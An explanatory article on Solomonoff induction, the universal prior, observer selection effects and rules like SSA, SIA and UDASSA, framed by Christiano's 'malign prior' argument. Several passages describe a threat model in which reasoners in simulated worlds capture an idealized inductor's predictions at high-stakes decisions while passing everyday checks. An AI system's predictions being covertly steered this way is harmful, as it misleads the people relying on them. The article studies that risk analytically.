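# Observer selection effects and whether hypotheses containing agents dominate idealized induction

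## What are the universal prior and observer selection effects?

Solomonoff induction is an idealized method for predicting the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964, and computer scientists and philosophers have since used it to model how a reasoner with unlimited computing power would learn from experience. An observer selection effect is a bias in evidence that arises because every observation needs an observer in a position to make it. Solomonoff induction belongs to the mathematics of computation, and selection effects have been studied mostly in cosmology and philosophy, but both bear on a dispute that Paul Christiano opened in 2016. An ideal predictor of this kind treats every computable world as a possible explanation of its data. Some of those worlds would contain reasoners, some of whom might want to influence the predictor, and the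 dispute is about whether they could end up controlling its predictions.

### Weighing programs

The data in Solomonoff's scheme are a single string of 0s and 1s, which can encode a camera feed or a lifetime of nerve signals. An *inductor* is any system that starts with prior probabilities and predicts its next observation by conditioning those probabilities on its past observations. Solomonoff's ideal inductor starts with the *universal prior*, which can be defined quickly with coin tosses.

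Take a universal computer, meaning one that can imitate any other computer given the right program, and call it the *reference machine*. It reads bits from an input tape and prints bits on an output tape, never erasing anything. Now fill the input tape by tossing a fair coin. A given program five bits long turns up at the start of the tape with probability 1/32, and a given program of n bits with probability 2^(−n). The probability that the machine prints something beginning with the string x is therefore

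M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. (A program that merely adds unread bits to a shorter one does not count again.) M is the universal prior. Marcus Hutter's short guide to the field, *Algorithmic Information Theory*, traces it to Occam's razor, Epicurus's rule of keeping every explanation that fits the data, Bayes's rule for updating on evidence, and Turing's universal machine, which makes the notion of a program exact.

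After the string x, the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 on the end. This calculation discards every program that has printed a wrong bit, keeps the relative weights of the rest, and gives the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that print a 1 next.

Suppose the inductor has seen ten 0s. On some reference machine, let the shortest program that prints 0s forever have 20 bits, and let the shortest program that prints ten 0s and then 1s forever have 30. Both fit the data. Their weights are 2^(−20) and 2^(−30), so the odds are 2^10 to 1, or 1,024 to 1, in favor of the shorter program. If no other programs fit the data, the probability that the next symbol is a 1 would be 1/1,025, or about 0.1%. These odds depend only on the difference in length, because each extra bit halves a program's weight. The number of programs also matters.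 If 1,024 different 30-bit programs fit the data and printed a 1 next, together they would weigh exactly as much as the 20-bit program.

The *description length* of a thing is the number of bits in the shortest program for it. If a theory gives only probabilities, the total also includes the bits needed to record what actually happened. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, illustrates this with a string that looks like coin tosses but is the binary expansion of π. The theory "fair coin" is very short, but it leaves every bit of the string unexplained, so its total grows by one bit for each bit of data. A program that computes π is somewhat longer but needs no extra bits to record the data, so its total is smaller once the string is long enough.

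### No computer can run it, and the choice of machine matters

The universal prior is uncomputable. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, traces the obstacle to an argument that Hilary Putnam made in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. If some computable predictor eventually learned every computable sequence, a program could run that predictor at each step and print a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The output would be a computable sequence on which the predictor never gives the correct next bit better than even odds, so no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence.

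A computer can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel for longer and longer and adding the weight of each one that prints x. The total only rises toward the true value, but nobody can tell how much is still missing, because a program that hasn't printed x yet may still do so. Sterkenburg points out that for predictions, a longer run doesn't guarantee a better approximation, because a prediction is a ratio of two such totals. Some programs print x and then nothing more, so the probabilities that the next bit is 0 or 1 can add up to less than one. Users of the prior either rescale these probabilities or treat the gap as the chance that the sequence stops.

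Description lengths also depend on the choice of reference machine. If a second machine can run any program for the first with the help of a fixed interpreter, description lengths on the second exceed those on the first by at most the length of the interpreter. People often cite this result, the invariance theorem, as the reason why the choice of machine does not matter, but the differences it allows can be large. If each of two machines needs a 1,000-bit interpreter to imitate the other, any description length can shift by up to 1,000 bits between them, and the gap between two hypotheses by up to 2,000. If someone picks the sequence first and the machines afterwards, the difference, in Sterkenburg's words, "can be literally anything". For example, a machine could print a chosen sequence when its first input bit is 0 and behave like an ordinary universal computer when its first input bit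 is 1. This machine is still universal, and the chosen sequence has a description length of one bit on it.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes the choice of machine as a big open question with no answer in sight. The choice matters to the dispute about reasoners because a gap of ten or fifty bits can decide who controls a prediction, and the invariance theorem does not rule out that a different machine would reverse a gap that small. People who argue about such gaps generally assume a machine on which intuitively simple things have short programs, something like an ordinary programming language. This assumption is natural, but their arguments depend heavily on it, and it does not follow from the mathematics.

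### Laws and a pointer

The universal prior is a distribution over strings, and its formula has no term for a world. A physical theory contributes to the sum only by helping to print the right bits. The laws of physics are not enough to do this, because simulating them from the big bang produces the entire history of a universe, and the recording made by one particular camera is a minute part of that history.

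Hutter therefore splits a hypothesis into two programs. One, q, computes the universe. The other, s, takes that universe as input and extracts a single observer's observations, so it has to contain the observer's location, its orientation and what it can perceive. Hutter's rule is to choose the pair with the smallest Length(q) + Length(s) among those that reproduce all past observations. The universal prior keeps all the pairs and weights each by 2^(−(Length(q) + Length(s))). In the later dispute, s is usually called the *pointer*, or bridge rule.

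If the pointer weren't counted, some useless theories would look very simple. Consider a program that prints the whole numbers in binary, one after another: 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. It is tiny, and its output contains every finite string, including a complete description of our universe. It is useless as a theory because saying where in the output our universe sits takes about as many bits as writing the universe out. The same trade-off between simpler laws and a longer pointer appears in astronomy. A Sun-centred model needs an extra transformation of coordinates in s to recover what people see from Earth, and it beats an Earth-centred model of equal accuracy only if q shrinks by more than s grows.

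Hutter roughly estimates that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity might take 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, and the shortest possible one perhaps a tenth of that. He estimates that picking out the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed takes about 75 bits, the Earth among eight planets 3 bits, and one human among seven billion 33 bits. The total is 111 bits, less than one percent of even the smaller estimate for the laws.

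These 111 bits are only index numbers. A program that uses them must also find stars in the raw output of the physics, then planets, then people. Coordinates would avoid the search, but it takes a little over 300 bits to single out one cubic metre and one second in the history of the visible universe. Either way, the program must also turn activity in a nerve or a sensor into the right 0s and 1s, and Hutter leaves perception out of his estimate. The true length of a pointer is therefore quite uncertain. However, the prior does not require the pointer to find the actual sensor. It can point to any place in any computed world where a short program can read the right bits.

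### Evidence that needs an observer

Suppose somebody catches a hundred fish in a pond, and every one is longer than six inches. If small fish slip through the net, the catch is not evidence that the pond has none. Nick Bostrom uses this example, borrowed from the astronomer Arthur Eddington, to introduce selection effects in *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*. He also discusses the 1936 *Literary Digest* poll, which took addresses mainly from telephone books and car registers, largely missed the poor, and wrongly predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose. In an observer selection effect, the "net" is the requirement that somebody exist to have the data.

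Intelligent life arose on Earth. Suppose that under one hypothesis it arises on one Earth-like planet in ten, and under another on one in a billion, but the universe has so many planets that it is bound to arise somewhere in either case. Anyone who asks whether intelligent life arose on their own planet will find that it did. Both hypotheses give that finding a probability of 1, so it doesn't change their relative odds. Polling every civilization in the universe would not help, because each would answer yes. The finding would count only against a hypothesis under which intelligent life probably arose nowhere.

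Hacking, Dowe and White, whom Bostrom cites, dispute even this simple case. They take the evidence to be that life arose on *this* planet in particular, which is more likely if life arises easily. Bostrom thinks this is the wrong way to state the evidence. Whether a hypothesis should count as more probable because it contains more observers is a separate, harder dispute.

Selection effects raise the question of which observer one is. Not knowing the answer is called *self-locating uncertainty*, and it can remain even when one knows everything else about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) retells David Lewis's story of two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is. In John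 Perry's version, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library reads a biography of himself without realizing it is about him.

In Hutter's scheme, the pointer s serves as the arrow. Two pairs with the same q and different s describe the same world but pick out different observers in it. If both fit the data, the universal prior assigns them odds just as it does for rival laws. The odds are even if the two pointers are equally long, and about a thousand to one in favor of the shorter if the other needs ten more bits. Bostrom proposes reasoning as if one were a random observer from a suitable class, which requires deciding what counts as an observer. Hutter avoids that decision by drawing at random from programs, including those that point at rock or empty space, and eliminating every place where the observed record does not occur.

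### What "dominate" could mean

If every computable world is a hypothesis, the sum includes worlds with inhabitants. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few simple rules, is a standard example of how little code a rich world might need. Mark Xu argues in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that many programs contain agents with preferences, and that these agents will try to influence the prior and will be able to. In Cole Wyeth's restatement, from *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, somebody in one world predicts with the universal prior, and a civilization in another, simple world wishes to influence that user. Such a hypothesis gets the right bits by pointing to an unusual place in its world, where reasoners have written them down. It stays in the sum for as long as the bits match. The question is whether such worlds get too much weight, enough to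 pull predictions away from what will happen in the inductor's real surroundings.

People often ask whether hypotheses containing agents "dominate". Mathematicians use the word for a property of the universal prior M: for each computable hypothesis, the probability M assigns never falls below some fixed fraction of the probability that hypothesis assigns. In this dispute, the word refers to the share of weight that hypotheses with agents hold, and people use it for at least three different claims.

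The claim that hypotheses containing agents dominate might mean that programs containing interested reasoners have most of the prior probability before any data is observed. That is hard to believe on an ordinary reference machine, where very short programs that print only 0s, or repeat a small block forever, account for a good part of the total. This reading also matters little for prediction, because a few seconds of camera footage eliminate the programs that print only 0s, and predictions depend on the programs that remain.

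Dominance might instead mean that programs containing agents hold most of the posterior on ordinary data, say after a year of readings from a weather station. Only programs that printed the whole record correctly would remain. Suppose the real physics with a pointer to the station took 20,000 bits, and a rival world with reasoners in it took 19,990. The rival would hold 99.9 percent of the weight between the two. If it took 20,010 bits, it would hold 0.1 percent. But even a 99.9 percent share need not give the reasoners any influence over the forecasts, because if they copy out the station's readings faithfully, their world produces the same predictions as the physics does.

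Christiano's argument depends most on the narrower claim that such programs hold most of the posterior at a few important decisions. In a passage that the blogger nostalgebraist quotes in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the reasoners begin by gaining control over the parts of the prior that important decisions rest on. Different programs fit different strings, so their shares after one string are little guide to their shares after another. Reasoners could ignore weather stations and reproduce only the record of a machine whose next prediction will determine, for instance, how a government spends a fortune. Their programs might then have nearly all the weight after that string and a negligible share after almost every other. Someone who checked the inductor only on everyday forecasts would find nothing wrong. At the string that matters, the outcome would depend on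 whether it takes fewer bits to specify the real laws and a pointer to the real sensor, or some simpler laws and a pointer to whatever the reasoners chose to write.

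## Should you favour hypotheses with more observers?

Philosophers and cosmologists have argued for decades over whether, when two hypotheses fit your evidence equally well, you should favour the one that contains more observers. Reasoners who can write down one copy of an observer's record can write down a million, and whether the extra copies should make their world more probable is a case of this question. Most of the argument concerns two rules, each of which has consequences that are hard to believe.

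### Two rules

Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, begins with a case that few people dispute. A hundred prisoners are in separate cells, ninety of them blue on the outside and ten red, and no prisoner can see the color of his own. Each should be 90 percent confident that his cell is blue. If they all assigned the same probability but it wasn't 90 percent, someone could offer them bets that they would accept and that would be certain to lose them money as a group.

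The *self-sampling assumption* (SSA) extends this reasoning. It is the rule that you should reason as if you were a random member of all the observers who actually exist in your *reference class*, the group from which you treat yourself as a sample. No sampling actually took place, and Bostrom says explicitly that the rule only fixes conditional probabilities. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropics* rejects the approach as incoherent, partly because the approach does not connect with selection effects as statisticians understand them. The complaint has some force. Unlike a pollster, who knows how she picked her respondents, we know of no process that picked you. But the prisoners still need some probability for blue, and it is hard to defend any figure except 90 percent.

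The *self-indication assumption* (SIA) treats your existence as evidence in itself: you should favor hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in your situation they contain. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority*, writes both rules as ways of updating a prior. Let P(W) be the probability of a world W on ordinary evidence, before you ask which observer you are. Let n(W) be the number of observers in W who have exactly your evidence, and r(W) the number in your reference class. The new weight of W is

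SSA: P(W) × n(W)/r(W)

SIA: P(W) × n(W)

and dividing each weight by the sum over all worlds turns the weights into probabilities. SSA thus depends on a fraction of observers and SIA on a number.

Suppose a small world contains one observer and a large world contains 1,000. All of them share your evidence and belong to your reference class, and the two worlds have equal prior probability. Under SSA, the odds stay even because the fraction of observers who share your evidence is 1 in both worlds. Under SIA, the odds become 1,000 to 1 in favour of the large world. This is equivalent to shortening the large world's description by about ten bits, since 1,000 is about 2^10.

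Now suppose everyone starts in the dark. When the lights come on, the one person in the small world is wearing a red jacket. In the large world, one person is wearing red and 999 are wearing blue. You see that your jacket is red. Each world has only one observer with your evidence, so SIA now gives even odds. Under SSA the fractions are 1/1 and 1/1,000, so the odds are 1,000 to 1 for the *small* world. Each rule gives even odds at one stage and extreme odds at the other. Carlsmith points out that the best-known objections to both rules are mostly versions of this example.

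### Doomsday and the reference class

The standard objection to SSA is the *doomsday argument*, which the philosopher John Leslie developed and credited to the physicist Brandon Carter. If all humans are numbered in order of birth, your number is roughly 100 billion. In Bostrom's illustration, the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion, because the species dies out fairly soon, or 200 trillion. The initial probabilities are 5 percent for the smaller total and 95 percent for the larger.

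With all humans as the reference class, the chance of having your particular birth number is 1 in 200 billion if the total number of humans is small and 1 in 200 trillion if it is large. The first chance is 1,000 times the second, so the odds of early extinction rise from 5:95 to 5,000:95, and its probability rises from 5 percent to 98 percent. Bostrom used a birth number of 60 billion, but any number below 200 billion gives the same result.

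The doomsday argument raises the probability of early extinction without showing that extinction is near. Someone who starts with one chance in a million for the smaller total ends up at about one in a thousand. One person can be a large enough sample to justify such a shift if the argument's assumptions hold. Bostrom compares it to drawing a single ball from an urn that holds either ten numbered balls or a million, with even odds. If the ball is number 7, the probability that the urn holds ten balls rises from 50 to 99.999 percent. People dispute whether your birth number is like the number on the ball.

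The answer also depends heavily on your reference class, the set of observers from which you treat yourself as randomly drawn. Carlsmith imagines that God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates one human and nine chimpanzees, and on tails ten humans. You find that you are human. If chimpanzees belong to your reference class, the probability of heads is 1/11, and if they don't, it is 1/2. Similarly, the doomsday argument fails if our distant descendants are computer emulations of brains and the class excludes such emulations. Bostrom excludes rocks and bacteria but leaves many borderline cases open, and suggests that rational people may differ over the class as they differ over priors. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, finds the comparison unconvincing because a prior expresses beliefs about the world, and the choice of a reference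 class has no connection with any such belief.

The obvious fix, restricting the reference class to observers with exactly your evidence, fails in a simple case. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people either way. On heads, one gets a red jacket and nine get blue, and on tails, all ten get red. If you see that your jacket is red, tails should be ten times as likely as heads. But if the class includes only people who see red jackets, everyone in it has a red jacket either way, so the odds don't change. In cases like the 1,000 jackets, Bostrom wants even odds both before and after the lights come on, and he gets them by letting the class change with the evidence. Carlsmith replies that the class that produces this result also blocks the update in the ten-jacket case, which Bostrom accepts.

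Neal's further test is to pair observers up and see whether they agree. Suppose that under theory A there are ten humans and ten Martians, and under theory B ten humans and 1,000 Martians. Under both, every human has one Martian partner, and any remaining Martians have none. Suppose also that each species uses only its own members as the reference class. A human was sure to have a partner under either theory, so she gives them even odds. Her Martian partner was sure to have one under A but had only a 1 in 100 chance under B, so he gives A odds of 100 to 1. They will disagree even if they share everything they know. They would agree if both used a class containing both species, but then each would have to know about every kind of observer they might need to agree with. Under SIA they agree without needing such a class, because ten paired humans and ten paired Martians exist under either theory.

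A wide reference class causes other problems for SSA. If you are the only person in existence, and a fair coin toss will decide whether a million more people are created, all easy to tell apart from you, SSA implies that you should be almost certain the coin will land on the side that creates nobody. Carlsmith's next case is worse. A boulder is rolling toward a puppy, and you have a button that would create a trillion such people. If you firmly resolve to press it unless the boulder swerves, SSA raises the chance of a swerve from one in a billion to odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favor. It is hard to accept that making a plan could give you this evidence about a boulder.

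### The presumptuous philosopher

SIA exactly cancels the doomsday shift. Bostrom treats SIA as a step taken before SSA, in which you multiply each world's prior by the number of observers in the reference class. In the example, this step divides the odds on early extinction by 1,000, because that world has 200 billion people rather than 200 trillion. Updating on your birth number under SSA then multiplies the odds by 1,000, which returns them to 5:95. The cancellation holds for any reference class that includes everyone with your evidence, because r(W) × n(W)/r(W) = n(W). Carlsmith thinks this two-step description undersells SIA. On his formula, n(W) is 1 in both cases, because one person has your birth number whether the total is 200 billion or 200 trillion, so there is no shift to cancel.

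The difficulty comes when observers don't know how many of them there are. In Bostrom's story of the *presumptuous philosopher*, physicists have two candidate theories that the evidence supports equally. One implies a universe with a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are preparing a cheap experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second theory's larger population already makes it a trillion times more likely, an advantage of about 40 bits. Even if the experiment favored the first theory by a million to one, the philosopher would still favor the second by a million to one.

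Bostrom thinks this is reason enough to reject SIA. He argues that SIA would be right if somebody had picked you from a list of all *possible* observers and then checked whether you existed, because the answer might have been no. But you could never have learned that you did not exist. Only actual observers ever ask the question, so he thinks you should treat yourself as a sample from actual observers only.

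Carlsmith grants that the philosopher's confidence is a bad result but argues that SSA produces it too. Suppose Earth is at the center of a finite sphere of space, where everyone can tell whether they are at the center. Two theories disagree about how big the sphere is, and so about how many other observers there are. Under SIA, the experiment has to settle the question, because the number of people with our evidence is the same on both theories. Under SSA, with all observers in the reference class, we would be a much smaller fraction of the bigger sphere's population, so a philosopher who believed in SSA could announce that the universe is the *smaller* one without doing the experiment.

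His best argument, I think a reader might fairly say, concerns people who die.

Suppose God creates ten people in the dark, one in a red jacket and nine in blue, and then tosses a coin. On heads he kills the nine in blue, and on tails he kills the one in red. He then rings a bell, and you are alive to hear it. SSA and SIA both give a 10 percent probability that your jacket is red, because that was the probability before the killing and your chance of survival was one half in either color. Now suppose God tosses the coin first and creates only the people who would have survived, so that heads produces one person in red and tails produces nine in blue. SIA still gives 10 percent, but SSA gives 50. It is hard to see why a survivor's probability should depend on whether the others were killed or never created.

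Neal and Carlsmith also appeal to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Between the two wakings, they give her a drug that erases her memory of the first. When she wakes, her probability for heads should be 1/3 according to SIA, applied to observers at a moment, and 1/2 according to SSA. Over 1,000 repetitions there would be about 500 wakings after heads and 1,000 after tails, which favors 1/3. Defenders of 1/2 reply that Beauty learns nothing by waking, because she already knew she would. Carlsmith is wary of using bets to settle the question, because Beauty makes each bet twice after tails and should allow for this whatever she believes about the coin.

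### Using all the evidence

Neal would drop both rules. Under his *full non-indexical conditioning*, you update on the fact that somebody exists with exactly your memories, however trivial, according to how probable each hypothesis makes that fact. This method needs no reference class and doesn't use the fact that the somebody is you.

He illustrates it with an experiment that has between 1 and 20 subjects, each number equally likely. You are a subject, and you toss a coin three times and get heads, tails, tails. If you used only the fact that *a* subject got this sequence, you would calculate a 6.9 percent probability that there are 20 subjects and a 0.9 percent probability that there is one. These figures are wrong, because someone in a group of 20 will very likely get the sequence, so adding more people makes little difference. The chance that any given subject has all your memories is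 minute, so each additional subject adds about the same amount to the chance that someone does. When you include all your memories, the probabilities become 9.5 and 0.5 percent, a ratio of 20 to 1, which is also what SIA gives.

If each observer has a chance ε of having your memories, the chance that at least one of N observers has them is 1 − (1 − ε)^N, which is close to Nε while Nε is small. If ε is 10^(−15), a world with a billion observers has about a one-in-a-million chance of containing your memories, and a world with a trillion observers has about a one-in-a-thousand chance, so the odds favour the larger world by 1,000 to 1. But if one world has 10^18 observers and the other has 10^21, somebody with your memories almost certainly exists in both, and the odds are even.

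Neal therefore mostly confines the method to universes too small to contain exact duplicates of anyone. Within that limit he accepts part of the presumptuous philosopher's reasoning. He thinks it is correct to prefer more observers when two theories agree on the size of the universe and differ in how densely observers fill it, but that no clear conclusion follows when the theories differ in size. Carlsmith objects that the method fails once duplicates are allowed. If the ten people in the ten-jacket case have identical experiences apart from the color they see, then under Neal's method seeing red is no evidence about the coin, because somebody sees red whichever way it lands. The narrowest reference class produced the same mistake.

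### Infinitely many observers

Bostrom thought there were good grounds for believing that the universe is infinite, and an infinite universe with random variation would contain infinitely many observers with your evidence. Neal's method then can't use experimental results to choose between hypotheses. For example, astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation, the faint afterglow of the big bang, at about 2.7 kelvin. If it were really 3.1, someone would still read 2.7, through a faulty instrument or even as a Boltzmann brain, an observer with false memories that forms by random fluctuation. Someone is therefore certain to have the astronomers' evidence whichever temperature is correct.

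In an infinite population, the fraction of observers who are misled depends on the order in which you count them. This is a problem for SSA, which is supposed to help here because that fraction would be tiny. Suppose observers stand in an endless line, where every tenth one wears a red jacket and the rest wear blue. If you count along the line, one in ten is red. If you instead take the first red, the first blue, the second red, the second blue, and so on, neither color runs out and everybody still appears exactly once, but half the list is red. In such cases n(W)/r(W) is infinity divided by infinity, and SSA does not fix its value.

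SIA has this problem when you use it to compare two infinite worlds, and a different problem when you compare an infinite world with a finite one. If the infinite world has any prior probability above zero, even one in a trillion, multiplying by the number of observers raises that probability to 1. Bostrom objects that whether the universe is finite is an open scientific question that we can't settle by reasoning alone. *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* raises the same difficulty and questions whether the total number of experiences like yours is the right quantity to compare.

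One repair is to give observers weights that add up to a finite total, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The share of weight on red jackets is then the same whatever order you add it up in. But observers with the same evidence get different weights, although both SSA and SIA treat them alike. This is unavoidable, because infinitely many equal weights add up to either zero or infinity. The UDASSA proposal supplies weights of this kind, based on the description length of each observer's world plus that of its pointer.

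### Worlds that make copies

The rules still apply in finite worlds, but they disagree sharply about copying. Suppose an ordinary world has ten billion observers, one of whom has your evidence. A rival world, equally likely at the start, has ten billion inhabitants who have built some number of copies of an observer with exactly your evidence, perhaps as computer simulations like those in the simulation argument. The odds in favor of the copying world are as follows.

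| Copies made | SIA | SSA, all observers in the class | SSA, narrowest class | Neal's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | even | even | even | even |
| 1 million | 1 million to 1 | about 1 million to 1 | even | even |
| 1 trillion | 1 trillion to 1 | about 9.9 billion to 1 | even | even |

Under SIA, each doubling of the number of copies offsets one more bit of the copiers' world's description length, without limit. Under SSA with the wide class, copying helps almost as much at first, but the gain is capped at ten billion to one, or about 33 bits, because the copies can't exceed 100 percent of the observers. With the narrowest class, or with Neal's method, only the first copy helps.

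SIA favours the world with the trillion copies only if the copies share your evidence exactly. If they merely resemble you, and one observer in each world has your evidence, SIA leaves the odds even. Under SSA with the wide class, the copies then count against their world by about 101 to 1.

Carlsmith applies SIA to a second version of the boulder case. If the boulder swerves, a machine will make a trillion exact copies of you, each in a sealed white room, and you are about to enter such a room too. Before you go in, SIA gives the swerve a chance of one in a billion. Once you are inside and can't tell whether you are the original, SIA gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of a swerve. You can predict beforehand that you will change your mind in this way and that you will very probably be wrong. If the boulder doesn't swerve, you will be the only person in a white room, and by applying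 SIA correctly you will become almost sure that the puppy is alive.

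## How does the universal prior weigh observers?

An inductor that uses the universal prior does not have to choose between SSA and SIA, because the prior already determines how much weight a million copies of an observer add to a world. Each copy adds weight only through a pointer that locates it, and pointers take bits to specify. Some people treat this as a general rule for working out which observer one is likely to be. They call it UDASSA, from "universal distribution" (another name for the universal prior) and "absolute self-selection assumption".

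### Four ways to weigh an observer

The rule comes from an internet mailing list that the computer engineer Wei Dai started in January 1998 to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist. In his invitation, *ANNOUNCE* (1998), he asked, among other things, what prior one should hold over the universe one is in. By June, in *possibilities for I and Q* (1998), he had four candidate ways to weigh observer-instants (observers at a moment).

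One candidate gives every observer-instant the full weight of its world, much as SIA does. Dai rejected it immediately because simple worlds packed with observer-instants, such as the output of the program that prints all the whole numbers, would get nearly all the weight. Another candidate divides a world's weight by the number of observer-instants in it, much as SSA does. Both fail if that number is infinite. The remaining two weigh an observer-instant by the probability that the universal prior gives to a description of it, so they don't need a count. They agree about what one is observing now, and Dai noted that they depend less on what counts as an observer.

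Hal Finney, a programmer who wrote often on the list, stated the idea in its usual form in *UD + ASSA* (2005): "You are more likely to be a high measure information object". Measure here means weight under the universal prior. In *Summary of UDASSA*, he credits the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and the physicist Max Tegmark as well as Dai. Christiano reached the same idea in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (2011), five years before he started the dispute about reasoners, and then added a note that it was the same as Dai's.

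Finney suspected that most of the weight of observers like us comes from programs that first create a universe and then select an observer from it, as in Hutter's split into q and s. If K(W) is the description length of a world W, and ℓ_i is the length of a pointer i, the weight of a situation x is

weight(x) = Σ 2^(−(K(W) + ℓ_i)), summed over every world W and every pointer i that reads x out of W.

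Hutter's rule keeps only the shortest pair, so extra copies of an observer make no difference unless one of them has a shorter pointer. UDASSA adds up all the pairs, so copies can matter. Finney states that "copies count" but does not work out how much.

### Why the headcount has a ceiling

The machine has to know where a pointer ends, so no complete pointer can be the beginning of another. If 0110 is a complete pointer, the machine stops reading there, and 01101 can't be one. Now toss a fair coin and stop as soon as the tosses spell out a complete pointer. A given pointer of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), and no two pointers can come up together. Probabilities of outcomes that exclude each other add up to at most 1, so

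Σ 2^(−ℓ_i) ≤ 1.

This is the Kraft inequality. Multiplying both sides by the world's own weight gives

Σ 2^(−(K(W) + ℓ_i)) = 2^(−K(W)) × Σ 2^(−ℓ_i) ≤ 2^(−K(W)).

However many observers a world contains, together they can't weigh more than the world does. (Longer programs for the same world add some weight of their own, but they raise the total by at most a fixed factor.)

Take a world with 2^40 copies of an observer, about 1.1 trillion, and suppose that each has a 40-bit pointer. Each copy contributes 2^(−(K+40)), so together they contribute 2^40 × 2^(−(K+40)) = 2^(−K), the world's entire weight. If the inhabitants make another 2^40 copies, there are no 40-bit strings left for the new ones, so the pointers have to get longer. If they all stay equal in length, each needs 41 bits, and the total is still 2^(−K).

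The table compares worlds with the same laws but different numbers of copies. Each figure is a multiple of the weight the world would have with one copy at 40 bits.

| Copies | Bits in each pointer | UDASSA | SIA | SSA, narrowest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2^20 | 40 | 2^20 | 2^20 | 1 |
| 2^40 | 40 | 2^40 | 2^40 | 1 |
| 2^60 | 60 | 2^40 | 2^60 | 1 |

The values in the UDASSA column are high estimates, because a world reaches the upper limit only if every possible pointer leads to a copy rather than to rock or empty space.

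Under UDASSA, extra copies can make up for the bits in a world's pointer, but not for the bits in its laws. Suppose world A has laws of 1,000 bits and one observer with your evidence, whom it takes 40 more bits to point to. World B has laws of 1,050 bits and 2^60 such observers. Under SIA, A's pointer doesn't count and B's prior is multiplied by 2^60, so B is favored by 2^10, or about 1,000 to 1. Under UDASSA, A weighs 2^(−1,040) and B weighs at most 2^(−1,050), so the odds are at least 1,000 to 1 in favor of A. More copies in B would raise its odds under SIA but wouldn't change the UDASSA limit.

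The same limit keeps the sums finite in an infinite world. Suppose observers with the same evidence sit in numbered rooms, and a pointer is a room number in a code that marks its own end. One standard code uses 1 bit for room 1, 3 bits each for rooms 2 and 3, 5 bits each for rooms 4 to 7, and so on. These groups have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. The first 1,048,575 rooms hold all but about a millionth of the total weight. Carlsmith imagines a coin toss that decides whether God fills a million rooms or infinitely many. Under SIA, you become certain that the world is infinite, while under UDASSA with this code, the odds stay almost exactly even.

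### Where it agrees with SSA and SIA

If a world W has n observers with your evidence, and locating each one takes a pointer of ℓ bits, UDASSA gives W a weight of P(W) × n × 2^(−ℓ), where P(W) stands for 2^(−K(W)). SIA drops the factor 2^(−ℓ), and SSA replaces it with 1/r, where r is the size of your reference class. UDASSA therefore agrees with SIA when ℓ is the same in every world under comparison, and with SSA when 2^ℓ equals r.

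Which of these happens depends on how the shortest pointers work. If they are coordinates in space and time, their length depends on the size of the world and not on who lives in it, so UDASSA gives the same odds as SIA between two worlds of the same size. Between worlds of different sizes, the odds depend on how densely observers with your evidence fill them. The presumptuous philosopher's theory would gain its 40 bits if it predicted a trillion times as many of these observers in the same space, but nothing if it predicted a universe a trillion times larger at the same density. Neal drew nearly the same distinction for quite different reasons.

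But perhaps the shortest pointers list all the observers of some kind and pick the one at a given position. If every position takes the same number of bits, the list has length 2^ℓ, and the result is SSA with the listed observers as the reference class. If the list contains only your exact copies, their number cancels out, as it does under SSA with the narrowest reference class.

For the same reason, whether the doomsday argument works depends on how the pointer locates you. If the pointer gives your birth number by counting from the first human, its length doesn't depend on how many people come after you, and the argument has no force. If it picks you from a list of everyone who will ever live, it takes about ten more bits for a list of 200 trillion people than for a list of 200 billion, and the shift of 1,000 to 1 toward early extinction returns. Nelson (2007), in *What are the consequences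 of UD+ASSA?*, hoped for the first result. He argued that a short search finds you more easily than it finds a particular person in the middle of a galactic empire.

The Alignment Forum's *UDASSA* page presents this flexibility as the reason for calling the rule universal. Any computable rule for sampling observers is a possible pointer, with some description length c, so UDASSA gives every outcome at least about 2^(−c) times the probability that the other rule gives it. If nature sampled observers by a rule that takes 20 bits to state, someone using UDASSA would start at a disadvantage of about a million to one but could make it up by learning from experience. Carlsmith doubts that this is much of an advantage, since anyone can spread their confidence over several anthropic rules without the universal prior.

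### Being easy to find

Unlike SSA and SIA, UDASSA gives observers with the same evidence equal weight only if their pointers are equally long, and it is easy to invent cases where they aren't. In the code for room numbers above, room 1 takes 1 bit and room 10 takes 7, so you are 64 times as likely to be in room 1. On the machine that Carlsmith uses, the ratio for the same rooms is 27, because that machine reads numbers differently.

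In replies to the LessWrong question *what does solomonoff induction say about brain duplication*, one commenter imagines two identical cameras, with a gigantic iron arrow pointing at one of them. "The camera at the arrow" may be a shorter description than any for the other camera, in which case the inductor would favor the camera at the arrow. Another commenter uses a different landmark, a tiny black hole beside one of a few trillion identical computers, each running Solomonoff induction on different inputs.

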